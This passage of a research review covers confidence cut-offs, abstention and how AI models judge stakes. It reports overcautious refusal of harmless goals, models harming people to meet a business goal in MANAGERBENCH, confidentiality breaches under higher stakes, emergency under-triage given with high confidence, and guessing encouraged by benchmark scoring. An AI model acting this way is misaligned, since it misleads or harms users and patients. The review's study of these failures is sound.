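If only the mix of questions has changed, a deployer can reweight the old labelled cases. Each case's weight is how common its kind is now, divided by how common it was in the test. In the ward example, hard cases went from 20% to 80%, so each hard case gets a weight of 4 and each easy case a weight of 0.25. The weighted number of errors is 16 × 0.25 + 20 × 4 = 84, out of 800 × 0.25 + 100 × 4 = 600 weighted answers. This gives the ward's error rate of 14% without labelling any ward cases.

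The method needs enough unlabelled new cases to estimate the mix, and some old cases of every kind. Reweighting can't correct for a drug that never appeared in the test. It also reduces precision. Because 100 hard answers now carry most of the weight, the 900 answered cases give only about as much precision as 218 equally weighted ones.

Salem et al. found that reweighting raised Llama's coverage on the science questions from 29% to 38%. She et al. tried a related method, which adjusted confidence according to how much each question resembled the exam questions, but it left the AUROC on specialist questions at 0.503. By the method's measure, the specialist questions all differed from the exam questions by about the same amount, so the adjustment couldn't help identify which ones the model would get wrong.

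Under label shift, the weights should depend on the right answers instead of the questions, but the shift has to be detected first. Saeed and colleagues compared the mix of answers in each window of 50 decisions with the usual mix. This comparison caught 95% to 99% of base-rate changes that checks on confidence and on the input text had missed.

### Labelling local cases

Labelled cases from the new setting can deal with all three kinds of shift if the labels are current. A 10% target requires at least 29 such cases, so Salem and colleagues could certify nothing with 25. With 50 cases, Llama answered 28% of the science questions, and this coverage rose to 56% with 100 cases and 70% with 500. Adding the old exam cases to the 500 local ones reduced coverage to 42%, because most of the combined data then came from the old setting.

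Ma and colleagues found that 50 labelled examples already helped a great deal in correcting inflated scores. Harder problems needed fewer examples, because a small random sample of easy problems contains few confident mistakes to learn from.

The labels have to be accurate. When Salem and colleagues randomly reversed 5% of them, Qwen3-4B's coverage fell from 85% to 57%, and with 10% reversed it fell to 9%. Random errors at least made the system more cautious. An error shared by the model and the labels would be worse. If the reference database lacks an interaction that the model also misses, a dangerous answer will be labeled correct.

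### Adjusting the cut-off during use

When feedback arrives continuously, a system can adjust its cut-off after every case. With a target error rate of 10% and a step size of 0.01, a wrong answer raises the cut-off by 0.009 and any other result lowers it by 0.001. The increases and decreases cancel out when one case in ten is an error.

Kotte found that a rule of this kind worked well for gradual change. When the test data stayed in its original order, to imitate slow drift, fixed cut-offs missed the target in 15 of 25 configurations, while adjusted cut-offs missed it in only one. On the abrupt transfers between datasets, however, adjusted cut-offs failed as often as fixed ones, 14 times out of 16, with all seven step sizes tested.

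One reason is that the rule counts a withheld case as a success. If a system answers 20 cases out of 100 and gets 10 wrong, it meets a 10% error target by this count, although half its answers were wrong. A simpler possible reason is that Kotte's printed formula lowers the cut-off after an error, when a system that answers if the score is high should raise it. If the experiments used the formula as printed, they are a poor test of online adjustment.

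A stricter monitor withholds all answers by default. For each cut-off, it keeps a running statistical test of whether the error rate is below the target, and it releases answers only while the evidence is strong enough. Kotte's monitor never exceeded the target error rate on the 16 transfers, apparently because it certified none of them. On easier streams, where the target was achievable, it released 65% to 97% of answers.

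The monitor has to receive the right answer even for cases it withholds. Kotte proves that a system with feedback only on the answers it releases can't guarantee its error rate when the cases can change arbitrarily, because some changes would show up only through its mistakes. In the pharmacy, somebody would have to look up the withheld pairs too and report the results. For the dispensing machine, this is possible where a pharmacist already handles every withheld case.

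### Promising coverage as well as accuracy

A system can meet almost any error target by answering almost nothing. A hospital that has cut its pharmacy staff also needs a guarantee that the system will handle at least a certain share of cases. In *Certify or Refuse* (August 2026), Liu, Qiao and colleagues worked out what it takes to guarantee both under covariate shift, when the mix of cases changes but the right answer for any given case does not.

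The procedure tries a list of cut-offs fixed in advance. For each one, it uses reweighted old labelled cases to calculate an upper bound on the error rate, and new unlabelled cases to calculate a lower bound on coverage. It issues a certificate if some cut-off has a low enough error bound and a high enough coverage bound, and otherwise issues none.

Some guarantees are impossible to meet. Suppose the hospital wants an error rate of 5% on the ward, where a fifth of the cases are easy, and the score can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones on the hard cases. Out of 1,000 cases, the system can answer all 200 easy ones, with four errors, and 40 hard ones, with eight. That is 12 errors in 240 answers, or exactly 5%, so the system can answer at most 24% of cases. If the hospital needs it to answer 50%, more data won't help. The hospital has to get a better model or score, or accept a weaker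 guarantee.

When the promised coverage β is below the limit, the amount of data needed depends on the gap s between them. Let κ be the amount by which the error probability of borderline cases exceeds the target. Near the limit, ignoring constants and logarithms, the number of labelled cases needed grows as β/(κs)² and the number of unlabelled cases as β/s². On the ward, promising 22% coverage instead of 20% halves the gap to the 24% limit, so it takes about 4.4 times as many labelled and unlabelled cases.

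These rates assume that the weights are known. Liu and colleagues prove that if a deployer knows only an upper limit on the weights, some promises are achievable but no valid procedure can reliably certify them, however much data it has. Their practical version therefore assumes that cases fall into groups chosen in advance, such as wards, and that every case in a group has the same weight. In 1,024 simulated settings, it issued eight certificates, compared with 583 for a version given the exact weights. Neither version issued a false certificate. When Liu and colleagues tried to move a question-answering system from Wikipedia articles to news stories, the procedure issued no certificate, and a later estimate suggested that the promised coverage was unachievable.

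### Scores that transferred well

Some confidence scores remain about as well calibrated when the subject changes. In *Shared Experience, Separate Learning*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network as a probe for Qwen3-8B, using mathematics problems that the model attempted during its own training, including many early failures. On factual questions, the model's accuracy fell from 64% to 31%, but the probe's calibration error stayed at about 0.10. The error was 0.18 for a similar probe trained only on the finished model's answers and 0.32 for agreement among repeated answers.

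Ranking suffered more, with the best version's AUROC falling from 0.90 on mathematics to 0.73 on factual questions, about the same as agreement achieved there. Most customers of commercial models also cannot use the network or other probes. Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, reports that a predictor reading activations before the model answers also transfers to new datasets, but within a single field such as mathematics or factual recall.

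### What a deployer can test

A deployer can check whether a cut-off still works without the developer's data. It can run the system on its own recent cases without acting on the answers, have someone check a random sample that includes answers the cut-off would withhold, and use the sampled answers that passed to calculate an upper bound on their error rate. The same sample shows whether right answers score higher than wrong ones. If they don't, moving the cut-off won't help. Checking the sample separately for each ward may reveal a problem that doesn't show up in the average.

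The deployer should repeat the test after making its own changes to the system. When Salem and colleagues switched Qwen3-4B to a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, the error rate at the old cut-off rose to 20%, twice the target, while a more formal wording made almost no difference. Changing the model can be just as disruptive. When Ma and colleagues applied a score correction learned on Qwen3-4B to Llama-3.1-8B, using the same problems, Llama's calibration error rose by 0.46. Regularly rerunning a fixed set of checked cases could reveal that a supplier has replaced the model without changing the product's name. The reference answers for those cases need updating whenever medical guidance changes.

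Between tests, a deployer can watch coverage and the mix of answers without needing labels. In the ward example, coverage fell from 90% to 60%, which should have prompted someone to check more answers.

For the dispensing machine, local testing may be too slow. A pharmacy that checks 100 answers a day needs a month to collect the roughly 3,000 required for a 0.1% target. If its patients or drugs change noticeably in that time, some of those answers will already be out of date.

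## Whether models follow stakes that are stated to them

In the methods described so far, the model supplies an answer and perhaps a score, and a separate program applies the cut-off. It would be simpler for the student's app, the pharmacist's software and the dispensing machine each to state the loss from a wrong answer in the prompt. One model could then serve all three, but only if it abstains more often as the stated loss rises, and does so on the questions it is most likely to get wrong.

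### Why models learn to guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that ordinary tests reward models for guessing rather than abstaining. Most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than an abstention. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and it gave very little. Developers use these scores to choose between models and training methods, so the incentive to guess carries over into their products.

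OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5-mini differ in how often they guess on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 hard factual questions. o4-mini answered almost all of them, getting 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini declined 63.2%, and got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong. o4-mini is the better model by accuracy, but if each correct answer earned one point and each error lost one, it would score −0.56 per question and GPT-5-mini −0.05. When researchers told both models never to abstain, GPT-5-mini also guessed and was slightly more accurate, at 21.8% against 20.2%.

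Kalai and colleagues propose *open-rubric* evaluations, in which each question includes its scoring rule. For example, a wrong answer might lose 3 points, or abstaining might earn 75% of the credit for a right answer. Under either rule, answering is worthwhile only when the probability of being right is above 75%. Developers could add such rules to the questions in benchmarks they already use.

In February 2026, the researchers tried this on four frontier models with penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. With one exception, the models abstained more as the penalty rose. These are the average scores per question when an error costs 1:

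| Model | Penalty not stated | Penalty stated | Penalty stated, with consistency check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

In the consistency check, the model answers twice and abstains unless it judges the two answers consistent. Under ordinary accuracy scoring, the check lowered every model's score (Gemini's fell from 0.71 to 0.61), so a developer who wants a high leaderboard position has a reason to leave it out. When the scoring was stated to the models, a version of the check helped every model at every penalty.

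At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by always abstaining. SimpleQA is hard, and on easier questions a model can score well without ever abstaining, so these results don't show how often the models would fail a pharmacist. They also don't show whether the models overestimated their chances of being right, which is how Kalai and colleagues read the result, or estimated them well but failed to apply the threshold.

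### Answering a question and weighing a bet

An earlier study, *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025), tried to separate these possibilities. It gave six models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, multiple-choice questions with four options. Refusing always scored 0, while the scores for answering varied. In the riskiest setting, a right answer gained 1 and a wrong one lost 8, which makes the threshold 0.89. In the least risky, a right answer gained 8 and a wrong one lost 1, which lowers the threshold to 0.11, so even a random guess is worth making.

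The researchers also tried payoffs that required no calculation. A right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so refusing was always best. On graduate-level science questions, the models refused only 6% to 42% of the time. When the researchers replaced the questions with a bare gamble that had the same payoffs, worded 100 different ways, the same models refused 93% to 99% of the time. The models could evidently weigh a bet, but mostly failed to do so when they also had a question to answer.

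One version split the task into three separate calls, in which the model answered the question, estimated its confidence and then weighed the payoffs. With a loss of 8 for a wrong answer, this raised the average score on the science questions from −3.47 to −1.31, which is still much worse than refusing every question. Listing the same steps in a single prompt barely changed the score (−3.43). When the loss for a wrong answer was small, the separate calls made the models too cautious, and their average score was lower than when the payoffs weren't mentioned.

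GPT-4o's results suggest that using separate calls did not fix its overconfidence, which can lead to bad decisions even when the arithmetic is correct. With this setup, it scored −0.05 on the science questions when the penalty for an error was 8, but −1.12 when the penalty was only 4. Its stated confidence probably often fell between the thresholds for answering, 0.80 at the smaller penalty and 0.89 at the larger, while far fewer of its answers were right than that confidence implied. It would then answer at the smaller penalty and refuse at the larger one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet shows the same pattern.

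### Whether confidence affects the decision

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (January 2026), Wang, Zhou and colleagues tested ten newer models, including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, with penalties for wrong answers ranging from 0.1 to 100. The models' stated confidence and abstention rates barely changed as the penalty varied. Confidence should stay the same, because the penalty doesn't affect whether an answer is right. But abstention should have risen steeply on hard questions, since at a penalty of 100 a model needs 99% confidence to justify answering.

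On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, GPT-5-mini's average stated confidence was 67%. When the penalty for a wrong answer was 10 or more, a model needed at least 91% confidence to justify answering. At those penalties, GPT-5-mini's decisions about whether to answer matched its stated confidence only about a quarter of the time. Explicitly telling the models to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

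This seems to conflict with the finding that frontier models abstain more as the penalty rises. The models may explain the difference, because Wang and colleagues mostly used smaller or cheaper ones than Kalai and colleagues did. The two studies also used different questions. The form of the rule is a less likely explanation, because Kalai and colleagues found similar performance in a small check where they stated a penalty for errors instead of credit for abstaining.

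Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They first had models answer 1,000 multiple-choice questions with no option to abstain, and recorded the models' confidence. They then asked the same questions with that option. GPT-4o abstained 57% of the time, and its earlier confidence predicted its abstentions far better than the difficulty or wording of the questions did. The researchers had not given it a confidence threshold, but it behaved roughly as if it had one of 77%.

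To test whether confidence causes abstention, the researchers altered the internal activations of Gemma 3 27B. They calculated the average difference between its activations on high-confidence and low-confidence questions, then added or subtracted that difference while the model worked on new questions. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions with the strongest shift towards low confidence and 7.0% with the strongest shift towards high confidence. However, the researchers had sorted the original questions by how far the model favoured its best answer over abstaining. The shift may therefore have changed the model's inclination to abstain as well as its confidence, which makes the result less direct evidence than it appears.

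GPT-4o abstained more often as the stated threshold rose, but it was far too cautious. When it was 80% confident, it should have answered at any threshold below 80%, but it already abstained half the time at a threshold of 46%. The prompt may have encouraged this, because abstaining meant asking an all-knowing model for advice.

Gemma had the opposite problem. With the same prompt, it hardly ever abstained until the threshold reached 80%. Kumaran and colleagues tried 20 rewordings and chose one that made Gemma abstain on every question at a threshold of 100%. Confidence does seem to influence abstention, but the threshold a model applies in practice varies with the model and the wording, and can be far from the stated one.

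### What following a threshold requires

A high abstention rate can come from the wording alone. Dongsun Moon's *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (November 2026) therefore separates three things that a model needs in order to follow a stated threshold and benefit from it:

1. Abstaining has to be an available reply.
2. The model has to compare the threshold with a probability of being right.
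3. The model has to have a usable estimate of that probability, and use it.

Moon tested 12 checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during its development. They came from three stages in the training of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters: OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3. The prompts used Kalai and colleagues' wording for the threshold. Some also contained one extra line: "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." These are the average abstention rates on 500 factual questions:

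| Prompt | No threshold | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.75 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At a threshold of 0.75, the extra line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With the line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Someone who saw only the 92% abstention rate at a threshold of 0.9 might conclude that the models were responding to high stakes.

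With the extra line, abstention was already at 93% and could barely rise further. Without the line, it could have risen much more, but it fell at the higher threshold. In four other models, which abstained between 38% and 66% of the time with the line, the higher threshold raised abstention by at most 3.4 points.

By abstaining on almost everything, the models withheld many answers that were worth giving at a threshold of 0.5. Constant abstention is correct for a model that gives nearly all its answers less than a 50% chance of being right, and the finished OLMo 3 model got only 32% right when forced to answer the 483 of 500 questions it had declined at that threshold. But once Moon had corrected the checkpoints' self-evaluations using known answers, those evaluations picked out 46% of the questions on average, and 71% of the answers to those were right.

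Without the extra line, some decisions were also inconsistent. A model that declines a question at a threshold of 0.5 should not answer it at 0.9, unless the threshold changed the model's estimate. Across five thresholds, the checkpoints broke this rule on 1% to 40% of questions, and on 13.5% on average.

To check whether the models could compare a probability with a threshold, Moon showed each one its own answer, stated the probability that the answer was correct and asked whether to give it or abstain. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the checkpoints averaged 0.037 with the question attached and 0.182 without it, a pattern similar to Wu and colleagues' result for the bare gamble. The results for Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 are harder to interpret, because these models relied on their own assessment of the answer about as much as on the stated probability.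 Qwen3-14B, a larger model, reached 0.46 with the question attached, but when it had to decide about its own answers, the higher threshold raised its abstention by only 3.4 points.

The evidence on whether models use their own estimates is weaker. The checkpoints withheld about seven more correct answers per 100 abstentions than a rule based on their self-evaluations would have at the same abstention rate. But the difference ranged from 29 fewer to 19 more, and it depended on what the grader counted as an abstention.

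Wording affected abstention more than the stated number did. At a threshold of 0.75, abstention was 24% when the rule was stated as point penalties, and 35% and 10% under two paraphrases. It was 55% when the prompt gave permission to abstain but no threshold. Moon sees a similar pattern in *I-CALM* (2026), which tested prompts that announce a reward for abstaining. There, the presence of a reward seems to matter more than its size.

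Moon's main results concern small open models, and the frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested did respond to the threshold. The test is still useful for models of any size. A pharmacy could ask its system the same hundred questions twice, first with a stated loss of 1 and then with a stated loss of 99. If the system declines the same questions both times, stating the stakes had no effect on which questions it declined.

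### Training models to follow a threshold

Moon also tried to train the skill into OLMo 3, using examples with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The trained model answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, although it should have answered more at the lower threshold. After training on four thresholds, the model answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, with 64% answered at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75. This version scored better than always abstaining at 0.4 and 0.6, two thresholds it was not trained on, but it did not do so at 0.75.

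Both versions lost their caution when Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt, answering about 93% of questions at a threshold of 0.75. A pharmacy that asked for shorter answers could cause this without noticing. The two-threshold training worked better on Qwen2.5-7B, which did better than always abstaining at 0.75, but Moon trained that model only once.

In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (October 2026), Terven and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B with four variants of reinforcement learning, running each three times. They found no consistent gain from making the reward depend on the stated threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 reduced coverage by 2.0 percentage points in a variant whose rewards depended on the threshold, and by 2.2 points in one whose rewards did not.

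The training method may be part of the cause. It compares several responses to the same question and reinforces those that earn more reward than the others. If every response is an answer rather than an abstention, a higher threshold lowers all the rewards by the same amount and leaves the comparison unchanged. The model can therefore learn about the threshold only from questions where it answers in some attempts and abstains in others.

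A developer could instead train a separate model for each level of stakes, but the evidence on this is mixed. In *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) retrained models with different rewards for abstaining and found that coverage barely changed. However, Moon cites a 2025 study by Mohamadi and colleagues in which models each trained for a single penalty did better at high penalties than a threshold applied outside the model.

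### Applying the threshold outside the model

If a model states its confidence but doesn't act on it, a few lines of code can use that confidence to decide whether to answer or abstain. Wang and colleagues tested this on Humanity's Last Exam, and it raised the scores of all ten models when the penalty for a wrong answer was 10 or more. On a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty, GPT-5-mini improved from −0.54 to −0.09 and Gemini 3 Flash from −0.52 to −0.17. All ten still scored worse than they would have by always abstaining, because their stated confidence was too high. Gemini 3 Flash's stated confidence averaged 89%, with a calibration error of 0.50.

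Correcting the scores first gives better results, as long as the questions are similar to those used to learn the correction. With Moon's corrected self-evaluations, the 12 checkpoints answered 46% of questions at a threshold of 0.5, 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9. The corrected scores clearly beat the models' own decisions at 0.5, but the advantage was small or uncertain at the higher thresholds. When Moon applied a correction learned on TriviaQA to PopQA, another set of trivia questions, the system answered 29% of questions at 0.75 and scored worse than always abstaining. A correction learned on PopQA was too cautious on TriviaQA. For OLMo 3 at a threshold of 0.75, a correction based on 100 labelled cases did not beat always abstaining, but one based on 200 did.

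Terven and colleagues had more success with a separate selector, an add-on to Qwen3-14B trained on 8,000 checked answers to predict whether a new answer was right. Compared with a corrected self-evaluation, the selector raised average coverage on TriviaQA from 20.2% to 30.9% and lowered the error rate among released answers from 23.0% to 14.5%. Most of the extra coverage came at a threshold of 0.85, where the self-evaluation released only two answers to 2,000 questions. On a second question set, 43% of the answers the selector released were wrong, and it scored slightly worse than always abstaining.

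Zhang and colleagues make the strongest case for keeping the threshold outside the model. They compared a model trained to abstain with an untrained model paired with a separate program that withheld its doubtful answers, and adjusted the program until both setups answered the same share of questions. When the program scored answers by semantic entropy, the two setups were equally good at choosing what to withhold, with about 84% of each one's abstentions falling on questions that the untrained model had got wrong. The trained model still made fewer errors, but only because its training had also improved its answers.

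Zhang and colleagues therefore trained models purely for accuracy and used a separate threshold on a probe's score to decide when to abstain. In tests on three open models and three sets of factual questions, the average error rate was 1.5 percentage points lower than with the best of three methods that train abstention, and 8 to 9 points lower than with the other two. The advantage over the best method was inconsistent, with the separate threshold winning 17 of 27 comparisons. But the deployer can change the threshold for each decision class without retraining, so this approach would be preferable even if the error rates were equal.

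### Newer models

No published test of stated penalties seems to cover the leading models released since mid-2026. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) provides indirect evidence. It revisits splitting the task, by having eleven models extract the relevant information and assess their confidence before answering. With a threshold of 0.90, the share of questions answered wrongly fell from 13.1% to 8.9%, and the models still answered 87.6% of the questions. If a correct answer earned 1 point and an error lost 9, the average score would rise from about −0.31 to −0.01. Assessing confidence in separate stages therefore still helps a good deal, but here it only brings the models level with always abstaining, which would score 0.

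*Commit or Abstain?* (2026) tested models on choosing the legal holding that fits a case, including questions where none of the listed holdings was right. On those questions, Gemini 3.8 Flash picked a wrong holding 38% of the time, GPT-6 Luna 67%, Claude Haiku 5.5 81%, and the much older GPT-4o-mini 86%. All four rarely abstained when a right holding was available, so their problem was too little caution, whereas Moon's checkpoints abstained on almost everything once the prompt mentioned abstaining. The reported results involve no stated penalty for a wrong pick. Adding penalties of several sizes to the same questions would show whether these newer models respond to stakes.

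## Whether models recognise stakes that nobody states

Users rarely say how much a wrong answer would harm them, so a model has to infer the stakes from what they write. It has to represent the situation internally as serious, judge how serious it is, and change its answer accordingly. A model can do one of these without the others.

### Detecting that a conversation is serious

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise conversations in which a model's output could have serious consequences. The probes read activations from one of Llama-3.3-70B's 80 layers. To create the training examples, GPT-4o invented situations, wrote user messages about them in varied tones, lengths and languages, and rated the stakes of each message from 1 to 10. The researchers discarded every message rated from 4 to 7, along with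 messages containing words, such as "trivial", that revealed the stakes.

The probe used for most of the tests calculates two numbers for each token, one for how serious it looks and one for how much weight it should get, and combines them into a score. On six new datasets, including medical notes and conversations between doctors and patients, its average AUROC was above 0.91. Separate language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters did about as well but needed roughly a million times more computation. The probe needs so little because it reuses activations that Llama has already produced while answering the user.

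The probe is less usable than its AUROC suggests. With a cut-off that wrongly flagged 1% of low-stakes conversations, it caught only 43% of high-stakes ones, and the best language model caught 55%. Half the test conversations were high-stakes, which is unlikely in ordinary use. If 1,000 conversations in 100,000 were high-stakes, the probe would catch 430 of them and raise 990 false alarms. McKenzie and colleagues therefore recommend it as a first filter, with a larger model checking the conversations where the probe is least certain. In this arrangement, one 8-billion-parameter model did as well checking only 40% of the conversations as it did checking all of them without the probe.

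GPT-4o also labelled the test conversations, and people who labelled a sample largely agreed with it. The researchers again removed the ambiguous conversations, so the test covers only those that are clearly serious or clearly trivial. A bare question about two drugs might well be neither. Single words could also mislead the probe. It flagged a message about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors", and stopped flagging it when the researchers deleted "emergency".

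A probe can find information that the model never uses. In *Can You Trust an LLM with Your Life-Changing Decision?*, Cahyono and Subramanian (2025) tested for a causal link in Qwen2.5-7B with the method that Kumaran and colleagues used for confidence. They shifted the model's activations towards those for high-stakes prompts while it answered low-stakes questions, and report that its answers became more cautious. But in their printed example, the model responds to a question about walking or stretching with advice about buying a laptop, so the shift may simply have disrupted its answers.

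### Judging how serious it is

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. The following month, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues reported in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026) that it recommended less urgent care than the patient needed in 52% of emergencies.

The researchers wrote 30 medical scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as laboratory results. Each of the 60 descriptions had 16 variants, which changed details such as the patient's race and sex, or whether friends or family played down the symptoms. For each of the 960 variants, ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency, from staying at home to going to the emergency department immediately. Three physicians decided which levels were correct.

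The 52% under-triage rate comes from only 64 of the 960 responses. These covered four descriptions of two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). ChatGPT Health under-triaged 33 of the 64, telling the patients to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, and 28 of these were about asthma. In another 128 responses about stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta, it under-triaged none. The 52% is therefore a poor estimate of how often it misses emergencies in general.

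ChatGPT Health's explanations show that it sometimes noticed the danger and then dismissed it. In the asthma case, it identified raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of poor breathing, but also pointed out that the patient could still speak in full sentences. In 83 of 128 responses about patients who could safely stay at home, it recommended more care than they needed, though never the emergency department. Making it more cautious about everything would lead it to underestimate danger less often but recommend unnecessary care more often.

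Irrelevant information could also hide a danger. For one patient with suicidal thoughts, a crisis-line banner appeared in all 16 responses when the description contained only symptoms and history, but in none of 16 when the researchers added normal laboratory results.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was a misleading reflection of real-world performance, because health conversations in ChatGPT don't usually unfold as they did in the study. According to Medical Economics, the company also argued that the chatbot is built for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions. The study's prompt ruled out such questions. Ramaswamy and colleagues had already argued that real users are unlikely to get better advice, because they give less complete information than the study's descriptions did.

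Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested how much the format matters. They could not get access to ChatGPT Health in Australia, so they gave the 60 descriptions to six other models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They tried the original prompt, and also rewrote each description in a patient's words and let the models answer either freely or with a single letter. This table shows how many responses sent the patient to the emergency department immediately:

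| Emergency | ChatGPT Health, original prompt | Six models, original prompt | Six models, patient's words, free answer | Six models, patient's words, one letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ketoacidosis, with test results | 11 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 16 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 3 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma, with measurements | 3 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
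| Asthma, symptoms only | 1 of 16 | 4 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 2 of 12 |

Two language models graded the free answers, and the table uses the first one's grades. The second gave slightly higher grades. Averaged over both graders, the six models under-triaged 50% of these emergencies when they answered freely, compared with 17% with the original prompt and 21% when they answered with a single letter.

Many of the free answers were better than their grades. When ketoacidosis was described without test results, the models typically told the patient to check their glucose and ketones at once, see someone that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't check. The graders counted this advice as less than emergency care. Across all 60 descriptions, 60% of free answers made more urgent care depend on information missing from the description, and 37% asked the patient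 a question. A physician judged 20 of 23 sampled answers safe.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues conclude that much of the original 52% depends on the format. But the format doesn't explain the result for asthma with measurements, where ChatGPT Health did far worse than the six models given the same prompt. The researchers used only one variant of each description, but ChatGPT Health got that variant wrong too. They also point out that ChatGPT Health missed only one of the four emergencies on the variants they used. This overstates its performance, because the variant they used for asthma without measurements was the only one of 16 for which it sent the patient to the emergency department.

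The three physicians in the original study said the asthma patient had to go to the emergency department, but the physician who checked the replication disagreed. Disagreements like this make it hard to test whether a model judges stakes correctly.

More recent models still miss some serious cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested chatbots on questions about breathing problems.

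In that study, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4 of 50 high-risk cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash under-triaged 8, and Grok 4.1 under-triaged 11. Asking for a confidence rating may not help find such errors. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots under-triaged 23 emergencies and reported high confidence each time. They also reported high confidence for 96% of all ratings.

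A separate program could judge urgency instead. Bontrup (2026), in *Triage Accuracy of Jev and Open-Weight System One Decision Models*, tested 16 models that output a probability for each level of urgency rather than text, so a deployer can set a cut-off. The best one recognised emergencies from a few early answers with an AUROC of 0.87. With a 5% error margin, it could classify about half of users as having an emergency or not, and the rest would need to answer more questions.

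### Changing the answer

Even when a model responds to higher stakes, the change may not be an improvement. *CONTEXTADAPT* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2026) tested 12 models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, on pairs of scenarios with different stakes but the same professional rule. For instance, a doctor's duty to be honest with a patient applies whether the consequences of an omission are minor or serious. The models averaged 93.7% for following the rules when the stakes were high and 83.4% when they were low.

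Higher stakes made several models more honest with patients, with Llama 3.1 70B's score rising from 8.8% to 100%. But 10 of the 12 models became worse at protecting patients' confidentiality, although the danger was never serious enough to justify breaking it. Gemma 3 27B's score fell from 92.5% to 30%. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi suggest that models disclose more when a situation seems more serious, which is right for honesty but wrong for confidentiality. No doctors or lawyers checked the scenarios, and the three models that graded the answers were also among the 12 tested, though the overall gap stayed between 9 and 11 points whichever grader was used.

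*MANAGERBENCH* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025) compared how models rate harm with what they choose. Each model played a manager who could meet a business goal by harming people, or protect them and do worse on the goal. In a control set, the only harm was to cheap, replaceable objects, so sacrificing the goal was needlessly cautious. The models also rated the harmfulness of the option that met the goal, on a scale where 1 means much more harmful than the alternative and 4 means neutral. People gave the scenarios with human harm an average rating of 2.14.

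| Model | Rating of harm to people | Avoided harming people | Met the goal when only objects were at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.07 | 7% | 98% |
| GPT-4o | 2.49 | 44% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.46 | 56% | 85% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 1.83 | 87% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.99 | 96% | 13% |

Qwen3-8B rated the harm as most severe but avoided it least often, while Claude Sonnet 4 gave the mildest rating and avoided it most often. Recognising harm is therefore a poor guide to how these models will act. All of them became more careful when the harm affected 15% of people instead of 5%. But when the researchers added an instruction that only the goal mattered, Gemini 2.5 Pro avoided harm less than 1% of the time, down from 56%. The models had only two options, so the test can't show whether they would have looked for a better one.

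Newer models also respond to the size of a bet. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, offered models a choice between a certain sum and a gamble with two equally likely payouts. When the gamble was worth $10 on average, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 would accept about $9.50 instead. When it was worth $10 million, they would accept about $8.5 million, giving up 15% of the average for certainty. With the same increase in stakes, GPT-5.6 Sol went from giving up nothing to giving up about 8%, and Claude Sonnet 5 went from 10% to 24%. Two smaller or older models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 4 Maverick, hardly changed.

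This caution would suit someone betting their retirement savings but not a large fund that makes thousands of such bets. Either way, a deployer who tests a model with small sums can't assume it will behave the same way with large ones.

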